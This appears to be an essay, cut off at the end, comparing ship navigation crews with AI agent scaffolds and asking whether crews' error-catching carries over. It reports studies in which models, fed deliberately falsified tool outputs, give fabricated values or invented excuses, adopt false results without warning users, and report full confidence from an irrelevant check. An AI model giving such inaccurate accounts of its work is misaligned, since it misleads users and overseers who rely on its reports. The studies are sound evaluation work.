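# Where the comparison between ship navigation crews and AI agent scaffolds fails

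## The navigation crew, the agent scaffold and how to compare them

Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as the work of a whole system of people, tools and records, rather than of one person. Its best-known case is the team that tracks a warship's position, which Edwin Hutchins observed at sea in the 1980s while working as a civilian scientist for the US Navy. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats that team, together with its instruments and charts, as one "cognitive and computational system".

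Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to use the same terms for language-model agents. A language model on its own produces text. An agent scaffold, also called a harness, is a language model together with the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Like a ship's navigation crew, a scaffold has several parts that each handle a piece of the job and pass information along to produce a usable result. If the two are the same kind of system, what researchers learned about crews could help people explain, design or judge agents.

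A finding about navigation crews carries over to agent scaffolds if the mechanism that makes it true of crews is also present in scaffolds. Similar diagrams of a crew and a scaffold don't show that they share the mechanism, so we first need to look fairly closely at the crew's work.

### The crew and the fix

For most of a voyage, one person navigates alone. When a ship enters or leaves port, or otherwise has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations can become too much for one person and a team takes over. Hutchins followed such a team on an amphibious helicopter transport in San Diego harbour. He uses pseudonyms for the sailors and for the ship, which he calls the *Palau*.

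Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, describe the routine. Up to ten people take part, and the cycle usually repeats every three minutes. A crew member announces over the intercom when to take bearings, which are directions in degrees clockwise from north. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, then sight three landmarks that the team has picked in advance. The taker reads each bearing through a telescopic sight that shows the landmark together with a scale from the gyrocompass, and reports it as three digits. The recorder, on the bridge, writes the digits in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets them on the hoey, a tool much like a protractor, and draws one line per landmark on the chart.

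Other sailors measure the depth of water under the hull and watch the radar, and the team compares these readings with the visual ones from time to time. The navigator and an assistant supervise. Nobody on the team knows, or needs to know, everything that is happening at a given moment.

If a lighthouse bears 040 from the ship, the ship must lie somewhere on the line that runs through the lighthouse in that direction. A bearing to a second landmark gives a second line, and if both readings are right, the ship is where the two cross. But two lines almost always cross somewhere, so a wrong reading gives a position that looks just as good as a correct one. The crew takes a third bearing to catch such errors. Three lines rarely meet at a single point, because readings are slightly inaccurate, but with good readings they enclose only a small triangle, which is the fix.

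If a bearing taker reports 045 instead of the correct 040 for a landmark 2 nautical miles away, the line on the chart swings 5 degrees around the landmark. It then misses the ship's true position by 2 × sin 5°, which is about 0.17 of a nautical mile, or 350 yards. The two correct lines still cross where the ship is. If the three lines run roughly 60 degrees apart, the plotter, who expected a small triangle, sees one with sides of around 400 yards.

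The check has two limits that matter for any comparison. An open triangle shows that something is wrong, but not which of the three lines is at fault. To find out, the plotter needs something else, such as a repeated sighting or the previous fix. The size of the triangle also depends on the distance to the landmark. The same 5-degree mistake on a landmark half a mile away shifts the line by less than 90 yards, which might pass for ordinary scatter.

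Hutchins's description seems to be accurate for its period. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariners' forum thread about one of his papers on this procedure, a commenter writes that the paper's account matches what they saw on US Navy bridges from 1972 through 1987. The commenter adds that a second team in a separate compartment plots the ship's position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and as a backup if visibility drops. One recollection on a forum is thin evidence, but if it is right, the visual fix is only one of the crew's defences, and different people using a different kind of instrument can check or replace it.

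### Errors made and errors caught

Navigation crews interest people who build agents because of how they handle mistakes. For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams aboard several ships during real operations. They took notes throughout, made extensive audio recordings on two ships and recorded both sound and video on another. Every team did its job satisfactorily, but the researchers found "surprisingly high rates of error". The teams detected and corrected "virtually all" of the errors themselves, so someone who looked only at the final positions would not have suspected how many there were.

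So the crew was reliable as a whole even though its parts were unreliable. Agent designers want the same thing, because language models also make mistakes at a rate that nobody can reduce to zero.

Seifert and Hutchins think the errors are unavoidable because a crew has to train its own replacements while it works out the ship's position. Experienced sailors leave and inexperienced ones arrive, and much of what a team member has to know can only be learned on the job, so people will make mistakes while they learn.

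*Learning from Error* gives no count of errors made or caught, so "virtually all" could describe crews that miss errors at very different rates. A crew that takes three bearings every three minutes takes sixty an hour. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in twenty is wrong, which makes three errors an hour. If the crew catches 90% of them, a bad bearing gets through about once every three hours. If it catches 99%, one gets through about once every 33 hours, a tenth as often.

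The evidence is also limited because the researchers could only record errors that they or the crew noticed. Hutchins's years of experience as a navigator help, but a mistake that everyone missed would not be in the data. All the teams performed well, so the researchers also had no failing team to compare them with. Seifert and Hutchins list conditions that they call necessary for detecting an error. The list is a well-informed account of the mechanism, but they based it on watching crews that met the conditions and did not test what happens when one is removed.

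It has four entries:

- Access: whoever detects the error must have access to the faulty behaviour, or to some sign of it.
- Knowledge: the detector must know the process, or have some expectation of the correct outcome, so that what happened can look wrong.
- Attention: the detector must attend to the behaviour and compare it with that expectation.
- Perspective: different views of the task draw attention to different aspects of it, and so to different discrepancies.

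A conference paper with the same title (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989) states the second condition more narrowly, requiring only knowledge of the outcome. The longer wording is more useful for a comparison because a checker can succeed by knowing either how the work should be done or what it should produce, and a scaffold might supply only one of these.

The 5-degree error illustrates all four. The plotter has access to it, because the bad line is on the chart. The plotter knows that a good fix leaves a small triangle. Attention takes almost no extra effort, since nobody can plot a fix without looking at how the lines meet. Seifert and Hutchins stress that the procedure itself is built to expose errors, so the plotter does not have to remember to look for them.

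The plotter catches errors the bearing taker missed because they see the bearing differently. The taker may see only three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction in the world and fit it together with two others, and so can see that a reading which looked ordinary to the taker points at dry land instead of at the lighthouse.

To fix this at the source, Seifert and Hutchins suggest placing a full 360-degree display near the bearing takers, in place of the partial scale they see through the sight, so that they would think in directions and notice implausible readings themselves. But they also warn that a taker who knows what a plausible reading looks like may start to see that reading instead of the actual one. There would perhaps be fewer errors, but people in the two jobs would no longer look at the bearing in such different ways.

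Knowledge works differently. In one recorded case, a ship lay directly west of a harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured the distance the ship travels in an hour and marked off four times that distance from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor immediately objected that the ship could not keep going west to that point. Suppose the ship travels at 10 knots and is already 10 miles out. The novice's mark is then 40 miles from the harbour, and the ship would take three hours to reach it and four more to return. The right turning point is 25 miles out, which the ship would reach in an hour and a half, leaving two and a half hours for the return. The experienced sailor did not need to do this sum, because he knew roughly what a sensible answer looked like. He could also see which easier problem the novice had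 solved by mistake.

Sailors on these teams usually do the simpler jobs before the harder ones, so the person who receives a bearing has generally taken bearings too. Much of the crew's knowledge comes from this progression.

Access and attention both depend on how the crew arranges its work. Crew members catch many errors by overhearing each other. Seifert and Hutchins write that each member seems to take responsibility for every part of the process he can contribute to, whatever his own post is. The more the team does in the open, the more errors someone can catch. The layout helps, because the team works in four connected areas of the bridge, according to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a university summary of Hutchins's case. But listening takes effort that people also need for their own jobs. The stress of a heavy workload therefore produces more errors and leaves less attention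 for noticing them. Some ships post an evaluator, a qualified navigator whose only job is to check the team's work.

A single detector must have access, knowledge and attention, while perspective is a property of the team. If everyone in a crew had the first three but looked at a bearing in the same way, they would all miss the same errors.

### What an agent scaffold consists of

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, reduce the scaffold to a formula: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code. It assembles the text that goes into the model, processes the text that comes out, calls external tools, keeps track of the state of the work, and repeats this until the task is done or a limit stops it.

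A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds. Its context is the text it can read at one time, and the maximum length of that text is the context window. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Many instances can run at once on the same weights, each with different text in its context.

van Duijn and colleagues compare the context window to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge. External storage, such as a log of past work, resembles a notebook. The comparison is a good one as far as it goes, but the parts connect differently from those of a person. Only training changes the weights. What an agent observes during a task reaches the model mostly as text in its context, and it reaches the weights only if developers later use a record of the task for training.

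The remaining parts of a scaffold are its components. A retriever is software that returns stored passages judged similar to a query. An interpreter runs code the model writes and returns the output or an error message. A memory file holds text that can go back into a context later.

Scaffolds come in two broad forms: one model with tools, and several instances in different roles. A single task can illustrate both. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that must add a feature to a large body of code, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. Suppose the feature is an option to export monthly reports as a spreadsheet.

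In the one-model form, the software first builds a context from standing instructions, tool descriptions, notes on the project's conventions and the user's request. The model responds with text that includes a command, here a search for the code that produces the reports. The software passes the query to the retriever, adds the returned passages to the context and calls the model again. The model writes the new code, and the software saves it and runs the tests in the interpreter. Two tests fail, and the software adds the error messages to the context. The model corrects the code, the tests pass, and the model drafts a description of the change. The software then opens the pull request.

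The context fills up as the agent works. Zhou and colleagues call it the scarcest shared resource in any agent system, since retrieved passages, tool descriptions, instructions and the model's own reasoning all take up the same space. The usual remedies are to summarise older material, drop entries that no longer seem relevant, and load detailed instructions only when a step needs them. On a long job, the scaffold may also reset the context, starting a new one with only the notes or summaries that a person or program made from the old one.

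In a scaffold with several instances, one plans the job and divides it into parts, a second writes the code, a third runs the tests and a fourth reviews the result. Each has its own context and instructions, and often its own tools and permissions. An instance receives from another only what the software passes on, such as a plan, a changed file or a test report. A sailor is posted to a role that comes with training and a place to stand, whereas an instance gets its role from its instructions, and all four may run on the same weights.

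A scaffold can also include people. Zhou and colleagues describe three common arrangements. The software may pause for a person's approval before an important action, let the agent act and show a person the result before anything becomes final, or run on its own until a warning sign brings a person in. A scaffold with an experienced programmer reading every pull request has at least one member who resembles a sailor, and some findings about crews may hold for it only because of that person.

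The two systems appear to match well. The log corresponds to the memory file, the intercom to the messages the software passes around, and the plotter to the instance that combines the others' results. A test suite even works somewhat like the triangle, because it reveals certain errors without anyone looking for them.

### Who applies Hutchins to agents, and what they claim

Zhou and colleagues make the most explicit link. They cite Hutchins for the view that cognition resides in people, artefacts, representations and coordinated practices together, and write that an agent with a harness is "intelligible in precisely these terms". They describe the system's working intelligence as spread over the model's weights, memory stores, written procedures, tool interfaces, monitoring and the limits the software enforces. They call the harness the medium that coordinates these parts, and prefer to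 describe it as a cognitive environment rather than as infrastructure.

They take from this tradition what they call its core engineering insight, that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance, but they do not commit to its stronger claims about what a mind is. They judge the idea by whether it leads to systems that are more reliable and easier to combine and govern.

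That position is modest, and much of it is hard to dispute. Zhou and colleagues lean on an older point by Donald Norman, who studied how tools change thinking. A shopping list doesn't enlarge anyone's memory, but it turns the hard problem of recalling things into the easy one of recognising them. A memory file does something similar for a model. Their discussion of Hutchins covers his answer, drawn from the ship, to the question of where thinking happens, but not his observations about errors. A system can be distributed in Hutchins's sense without correcting any errors. A reader who misses this could conclude that the parts of a scaffold will catch each other's mistakes as sailors do, because intelligence is spread over them.

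van Duijn and colleagues reach a similar place by another road. They start from the extended-mind view of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, according to which a notebook that its owner reliably consults can count as part of the owner's memory. From this they draw a practical warning about the unit of analysis: an ability that a bare model lacks may appear once a harness surrounds it. They point to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where added steps of explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They are frank about how little anyone knows beyond behaviour of this kind. On questions such as understanding and self-knowledge they find the evidence for agentic systems sparse, and mostly absent when it comes to what goes on inside the model.

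The vocabulary of distributed cognition is very general, which is part of both its appeal and its difficulty. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) applies it to people who analyse data with phones, headsets and wall displays. The paper treats a glance at a colleague, a scribbled note, a gauge reading and a gesture on a tablet as events of the same kind, because in each case information moves from one medium to another. This works for designing interfaces, which is the paper's purpose. But a description that treats a colleague and a gauge alike doesn't show which of them could notice someone else's mistake.

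Hutchins describes computation as the passing of representations through various media, inside and outside people's heads, and explicitly makes no special commitment about what sort of computation goes on inside individuals. The sociologist Bruno Latour goes further in his symposium with Keller and Bazerman on Hutchins's book. He reads the book as saying that cognition has nothing to do with individual minds, and that the people who coordinate the media are "very lightly equipped". If Latour's reading were complete, it would hardly matter whether a sailor or a program held a given post.

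But Hutchins also writes that the persons in his larger system "cannot be described entirely in computational terms". The four conditions for catching errors require them to know things, attend to things and see things differently from one another. His account of how a representation travels is the part of his work that transfers most easily to software, but it leaves open what each member brings to the job, which the finding about errors depends on.

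### How to tell whether a finding carries over

This suggests checking findings one at a time, in five steps:

1. State the finding about crews, with the evidence for it.
2. Name the mechanism that produces it.
3. List what the mechanism needs from the members of the crew.
4. Look for each of these needs in the scaffold.
5. Judge whether the finding holds, holds with a substitute, or fails.

A finding holds for a scaffold when everything the mechanism needs is present in the same form. It holds with a substitute when something different serves the same function, and the substitute should then be examined separately. It fails when the mechanism needs something that no component, instance or person provides. A failure applies to a particular design, and the finding might still hold for another scaffold.

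Hutchins argues that a person working with a tool has abilities radically different from those of the person alone. As with Norman's shopping list, the tool changes the task. A plotter with a hoey finds where three lines meet by drawing them and looking, instead of calculating. The user must be able to operate the tool and read the result, but the tool doesn't need to understand anything. A model that writes a short program, has the interpreter run it and reads the output fully meets this requirement, so the finding holds for it too. Much of the enthusiasm for the comparison probably comes from cases like this one, where it is justified.

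Overhearing is less straightforward to compare. Crew members catch errors by hearing what others report and judging it against what they know, which requires a shared channel and listeners with attention to spare. AI instances do not overhear each other. A designer can have the software copy every message into every context, and the finding about crews may then apply to scaffolds, with copying in place of overhearing. But Seifert and Hutchins note that being able to observe more of what others do distracts people as well as helping them detect errors. Copying has a similar drawback in a scaffold, because the messages take up space in the context window that each instance needs for its own task.

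The same steps apply to the finding that crews catch virtually all of their errors. This case is harder because the finding depends on all four conditions at once. Crews and scaffolds differ in four relevant ways, and the table pairs each difference with the condition it threatens most. The pairings are an inference from the four conditions. Seifert and Hutchins, who were writing about sailors, did not propose them.

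| Difference between scaffold and crew | Condition most at risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrievers and interpreters do not understand what they handle | Attention, and with it knowledge | A component can hold the faulty item without comparing it with any expectation of what the item should be |
| The model's context resets | Access | An instance cannot check earlier work if no record of it reached the new context |
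| The parts gain no experience over a career | Knowledge | A checking instance has not learned the work by doing it in earlier posts, as a plotter usually has |
| One model may fill every role | Perspective | Maker and checker run on the same weights and may overlook the same things |

The pairs have exceptions. A context reset can also erase knowledge that an instance picked up during the task, for example that a certain test gives false alarms. A model that fills every role may still see a piece of work differently when its instructions and context differ, and how differently would have to be measured. The last row also raises the problem of correlated errors, which are errors that two checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would predict. If a maker errs on one case in ten and a checker independently misses one error in ten, one case in a hundred goes wrong unnoticed. If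 the checker misses exactly the cases that the maker gets wrong, the check catches nothing and one case in ten goes wrong unnoticed.

A verdict from this procedure is only as reliable as the second step. Seifert and Hutchins inferred the mechanism from observation, so a judgement that a finding holds is best treated as a prediction about the scaffold. Developers can test that prediction, because software can log every query, command and message, and they can plant errors and count how many the system catches. *Learning from Error* includes no such planted-error test of the crews.

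## Which parts can notice that something is wrong

A crew member who handles a bad bearing can sometimes tell that it is bad. We can test whether a part of a scaffold can do the same by giving it an input with the right form but false content and checking whether it flags a problem. This false-input test applies to a person, a program or a model, and it doesn't require settling first whether the part knows anything in the philosophical sense.

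A fair test must give the part some way to find out that the input is false, either from what it already has or from something it can look up. The test should also include correct inputs, because a part that objects to everything would catch every false input and still be useless.

### A bearing of 187

Suppose a lighthouse 2 nautical miles away bears 087, almost due east, and the recorder writes 187, slightly west of south. The line drawn on the chart is then 100 degrees off and misses the ship's true position by nearly 2 nautical miles.

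A program that stores bearings would normally check that each one is a whole number from 000 to 359. If 087 were entered as 187, the error would pass this check. Of the 27 ways to get exactly one digit of 087 wrong, 20 produce another valid bearing. The check rejects only the seven in which the first digit becomes 3 or higher.

A person who can see the lighthouse has more information than the program. If the ship is heading north, a lighthouse at 087 is off the right-hand side and one at 187 is almost directly behind. The bearing taker has just been looking out to the right, so if the recorder repeats 087 aloud as 187, the taker can object. The number 187 is a valid bearing and is wrong only for this lighthouse, which the program has no access to.

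### What retrievers and interpreters can signal

A typical retriever converts each passage into a list of numbers in advance, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a query q arrives, the retriever converts it too and computes a similarity score for every passage p, commonly the cosine (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. It then returns the few passages with the highest scores. Many retrievers also score the words that query and passage share. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) combined both kinds of score in a search tool that returned ten results per query, ranked by topical relevance alone.

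A retriever can signal that its store is offline, that the query is malformed or, if the designer set a minimum score, that nothing matched well enough. But it doesn't check whether a passage is true. Suppose a store holds two harbour notes, one giving the lighthouse's bearing from the anchorage as 087 and the other as 187. Because they differ by one character, they will score almost the same for a query about that bearing, and the wrong one may come first. If the retriever returns both, the contradiction at least reaches the model.

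An interpreter works differently but has a similar limit. It first parses the program, checking that the text follows the language's grammar, and reports a syntax error if, say, a bracket is missing. Then it runs the instructions in order. If it can't carry one out, such as a division by zero or a request for a file that doesn't exist, it raises an exception, which means it stops and returns a message naming the problem. Otherwise it returns whatever the program printed. So it can report that a program doesn't run, but not that the program answers the wrong question. The novice who marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour could have written his method as 10 × 4, and the interpreter would have printed 40 with no error.

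In Python, which agents often use, a whole number can't begin with a zero, so a model that types the correct bearing as 087 gets a syntax error, while the incorrect 187 runs normally.

An interpreter can expose false content when someone has written the expected output into the program, as a programmer had done in the failing tests in the spreadsheet example.

Testing each part separately can miss a fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, treats a silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool, including the wrapper code and the interface in between. For example, a database might return a complete answer, and the wrapper might pass on only the first page. Each part would work as its programmer intended, but the model would reason from a partial result that looks complete. Tests should therefore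 cover the whole chain as well as each part.

### Acting without being asked

Crew members watch one another's work without being asked, whereas a scaffold component acts only when the model or the software calls it. If a retriever returns a false passage at the third step and a contradicting passage turns up at the ninth, the retriever does nothing about the conflict.

The model also waits to be called, but it can then search again, open another source or rerun a calculation without being told to. So most of a scaffold's initiative comes from the model, unless the designer schedules automatic checks.

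Shah and Ozgur measured how much of that initiative models use. They generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented organisations and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Each of 587 questions had a correct answer that several articles supported. In one condition they placed a single false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. The models could still search and read for up to 100 rounds of tool use. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, so it hardly looked any further when the sources disagreed.

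People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur ran this comparison on a small sample from one of the four webs to confirm that the questions were answerable, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Because the experimenters put the false article at the top themselves, the result is evidence about the models that read it, not about the retriever. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) found a marked drop in accuracy with misleading passages that came from Reddit discussions of political claims and were not written for the test.

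### What models do with false results

*Tools Fail* (2024), an early version of the false-input test for tools, gave models the output of a deliberately broken calculator with no error message, and the models often accepted it. In that test, the model judged a single output on request. Tests from 2026 put the false value in the middle of a longer job, which is closer to the plotter's situation.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks such as booking travel or managing files. In some trials, the software introduced a fault into one tool call. Three kinds of fault produced an error message (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter). The fourth returned a value of the right type with wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. Models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of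 trials with an error message and in 58.8% of trials with a false value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so a false value raised that rate by only 32 percentage points. Kraishan concludes that agents watch for error signals rather than checking the content a tool returns.

That measure depends on what the model wrote, so a model that noticed something but did not write about it counts as not noticing, although the effect on the rest of a team is the same in both cases.

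In a second test, models noticed false values even less often, though this test counted only cases where they also acted on the problem. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded e-commerce jobs up to a chosen point and then let ten models continue from there. At that point the record held the correct value, a visible failure or a plausible false value, so every model met the same error with the same history. In one example, a profile tool labels a user who mostly watches local football as interested in "blockchain". Models noticed and acted on the false value in 21% to 34% of runs, and task success fell from 72–83% to 28–40%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results and still dropped from 76.5% to 40.3%.

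Models caught 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks strange only in context. Listing "blockchain" as a user's interest, for example, seems reasonable to anyone who doesn't know what that user watches. The bearing of 187 also looks wrong only in context.

A part that notices an error also has to act on it. A plotter who sees a large triangle but still draws the next course from it gains nothing from seeing it. In this benchmark, repeating the original query to the tool returned the correct value, so every error was recoverable. Among the runs in which a model noticed the problem, those that repeated the query succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that didn't.

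Some models state the right answer before giving the wrong one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools for 14 models and measured how often the false content appeared in the final answer. Plausible errors appeared on average 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for a second language model that summarised documents, and 35.5% for a code executor. Models often accepted false results that contradicted what they had already shown they knew. Without a tool, all 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to a monkey called Albert II after reading altered search results. Even when the false value was unrelated to the question, as when a search result named "11" as the German chancellor, models adopted it in 12.6% of cases.

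For two Qwen models that produce a readable reasoning trace, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs that ended with the false code result. It contained the correct value in more than 60% of these runs for both models. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user.

Six models adopted false code output 40.2% of the time when it came through a tool call, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool at all, so how the output was presented may not explain the whole gap. Still, the models could evidently recognise many of these outputs as wrong, and they didn't act on it in the tool setting.

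### Sailors as meter readers

Crew members, like software, can pass on false inputs without noticing them. The bearing takers Seifert and Hutchins watched were the first people in a position to stop a bad bearing, but they often behaved as "meter readers": they read digits off a scale and reported them without considering which way the digits pointed. Seifert and Hutchins write that the takers knew what the number was for but had little motivation to think about its meaning, and so missed errors they could have recognised.

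A bearing taker in this state would fail the false-input test. He might read 187 off the scale himself and report it while looking straight at a lighthouse in the east. But unlike a range check, he is able to notice the error, and something such as a puzzled question from the plotter may prompt him to do so. A retriever also lacks this ability. The evidence from Kraishan, Zhang and Yang suggests that a language model has it but uses it unreliably.

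The comparison is then about when this ability gets used. For the bearing takers, Seifert and Hutchins proposed a display of the full circle of directions. The nearest equivalent for a model is an instruction, and instructions have had mixed results. Kraishan told two models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection of false values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Yang and colleagues had some success telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. This lowered adoption of false code results from 40.2% to 30.4% and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of false search results further, but it also made the models doubt correct results, and their accuracy on those fell from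 94.2% to 90.9%.

The clearest success concerns a simpler failure, in which a tool returns something unusable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for exact values that only a tool could supply, then made the tool fail. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer (an unsupported value or an invented excuse). When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with the word "redacted", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before it answered, and dishonest answers across all types of failure fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

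That sentence seems to work like the display, because it makes the model address a question it could already answer. It probably worked so well because most of the failures were visible in the returned text. But a false bearing of 187 looks like any other bearing, so a model asked for the status of the retrieval could report it as OK without detecting the error.

A crew also has more chances to notice an error. Suppose that three people handle or overhear a bad bearing and each has only an even chance of noticing that it is wrong. If their lapses are unrelated, which is a generous assumption, all three miss it one time in eight. In a scaffold with one model and a plain retriever, only the model could notice that a retrieved passage is false. With the same even chance, it misses the error half the time.

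### Checks written in advance

Designers can add more such places by writing checks into the software. In the bearing example, suppose the same lighthouse bore 085 three minutes ago. A ship at 10 knots covers half a mile in that time, so the bearing of a lighthouse 2 miles away can change by at most about 14.5 degrees. A program that rejects larger changes will catch 187 but accept 097, which is also wrong. If the ship passes a buoy half a mile off, the buoy's bearing may change by far more than 14.5 degrees, and the program will reject a correct reading unless the designer allowed for that case.

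*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) measured how far such rules reach. The software automatically derived its rules from regularities in the records of 400 fault-free jobs, such as a price that is always positive, a status that takes one of a few known values, or a total that always equals a fixed function of another field. It then checked every tool result against these rules without waiting for the model to ask, which made up for a component's lack of initiative. For the hardest test, a person who had not seen the types of rule wrote faults based on real production incidents, and the software caught about 46% of them. It caught 25 of the 30 faults that appeared in a structured value, but only 6 of the 27 that appeared within a plausible piece of text.

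In a separate set of jobs, a warning alone did not change the models' completion rate. Adding a list of other tools that could supply the information raised it by 11.4 percentage points. A sailor who hears that a line looks wrong knows he can sight the landmark again, but a model apparently benefits from being told which other tools it can use.

There are two further mistakes to avoid with written checks. The first is testing them only on the errors they were written to catch. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) studies software that extracts figures from technical datasheets, and uses rules that check whether an agent used its navigation and cross-checking tools. On two further models, the rules caught every planted failure (32 of 32 and 21 of 21), but the failures were planted by withholding those same tools. An agent that uses all its tools on the wrong datasheet passes. The second mistake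 is inferring too much from a pass. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the problem was where things were located, but the available verification tool checked only whether the times matched. Some models called it, got a positive result and reported full confidence.

In practice, people still notice many of the problems. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite a study of one production system in which a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

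### Components that are themselves models

Some components, unlike a plain retriever or interpreter, use a language model. Some search tools now use one to write an answer from the pages they find, and an agent may have a second model summarize a long document. Such a component could flag a false input, for example by reporting that a number in the text contradicts a table in the same document, which a similarity score can't show.

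The model that receives the summary, though, has a harder time checking it. In the summarising task of Yang and colleagues, the second model returned five sentences without the source text. One altered summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, said the design used convolution instead of attention. A model familiar with that paper could object from memory, and models did adopt false claims less often for papers published before their training ended than for later ones. When models answered questions about a long document from a delegated reading report, they adopted the false claim 94.7% of the time. The agent is then like a plotter who hears three digits over the intercom and has no chart to check them against.

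Yang and colleagues wrote the false claims into the summaries themselves, so their experiment tested the model that receives the summaries, not the model that reads the documents. To learn whether that model would flag a contradiction, a designer has to test it separately by planting contradictions in some documents, leaving others untouched, and counting how often the summaries mention a problem in each group.

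## Who knows the result

A plotter who sees an open triangle knows that something has gone wrong. It is less obvious who knows the ship's position once the triangle closes properly, or who knows the answer that a scaffold returns.

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere writes in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* that only the ship's navigator, and perhaps his assistant, knows the result until someone tells the others in the pilothouse. The bearing takers, who supplied the readings, may never hear it.

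Now suppose a manager asks an agent how many of last month's 2,000 invoices lack an order number. The model writes a short program, the interpreter runs it and prints the correct answer, 37, and the model writes a reply giving that figure. Before the manager opens the reply, every step needed to find the answer is complete, but it isn't clear that anyone knows it.

### Giere and Vaesen on where knowledge sits

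Giere accepts that thinking can take place partly outside people's heads. He borrows the example of 456 × 789, which few people can work out mentally. On paper they only have to multiply single digits, write the results in the right columns and add them up to get 359,784. The person and the paper do the multiplication together. Giere says the same of a particle accelerator at Indiana University, where he spent time in the 1980s. He thinks that asking who gathers the data there frames the question poorly, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gather it together.

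He also limits such a system to the parts that affect the specific quality of its output. The accelerator runs on electricity from coal mined in the western United States, but the mine is outside the system because it only allows the machine to run. By this rule, a retriever is part of a scaffold, since a different ranking can lead to a different answer, but the power station that supplies the electricity is not.

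Giere does not extend this to minds or knowledge. He would keep the word "mind" for creatures with brains. In later work, quoted in Krist Vaesen's *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, he restricts belief and knowledge to the "human components" of a system. His example there is a person who uses a desktop computer to multiply ten-digit numbers. The pair can do something the person can't do alone, or at least not as quickly, but it would be odd to say that the pair forgot the answer or regretted forgetting it.

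The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied physics experiments at CERN that involved hundreds of people over several years, and concluded that the experiment itself had replaced the individual as the thing that knows. Giere prefers to state the result without naming a knower, as in "these scientific experiments indicate that p". No individual could have produced the result alone, but individuals can come to know it afterwards in the ordinary way.

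Vaesen thinks this position is unstable. He starts from an early programme for distributed cognition by Flor and Hutchins, in which people and artefacts are on a par because both pass on and transform representations. Vaesen calls this the parity principle. He adds the assumption that no part of a system does the whole system's job, just as no part of a watch keeps time by itself.

Vaesen's test case is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose work divides roughly into capturing data, sending them to Earth, making them readable, and turning them into knowledge. Vaesen argues that if the system's job is to produce knowledge, and only a scientist can take the last step, then the scientist is doing the whole job. The telescope becomes a separate system that supplies data to a thinking person, which is the picture Giere set out to replace. Vaesen also imagines the equipment doing all the calculations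 and writing "a brilliant scientific report" about the age of the universe. On Giere's terms, the report would not count as knowledge until a scientist approved it. This was a thought experiment in 2011, but it now describes fairly well what people ask AI agents to do.

Giere replied that Vaesen had misread the parity principle, which Giere rejects anyway. In his view, scientific thinking centres on people but extends beyond them, and only the people have states such as knowing.

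The last step of Vaesen's argument has a gap. The scientist turns an image into knowledge, while the whole system starts from starlight, so the two don't obviously perform the same function. He could reply with his own argument that depending on the telescope is not enough to make the scientist part of one system with it. The dispute is then about where to draw the system's boundary, and moving that boundary doesn't change the telescope, the scientist or the mistakes that occur.

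Vaesen sees three options: philosophers could allow artefacts to produce knowledge, redefine knowledge to fit the framework, or, as he prefers, keep to individual thinking until someone shows that distributed thinking explains more. Under one possible redefinition, a machine knows something if it carries the correct information. That makes the invoice case easy, but the interpreter's output, the log and a printout in a drawer would then all count as knowing the answer, even though some of them could never detect a wrong one.

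### Toon and Magnus on what Hutchins is committed to

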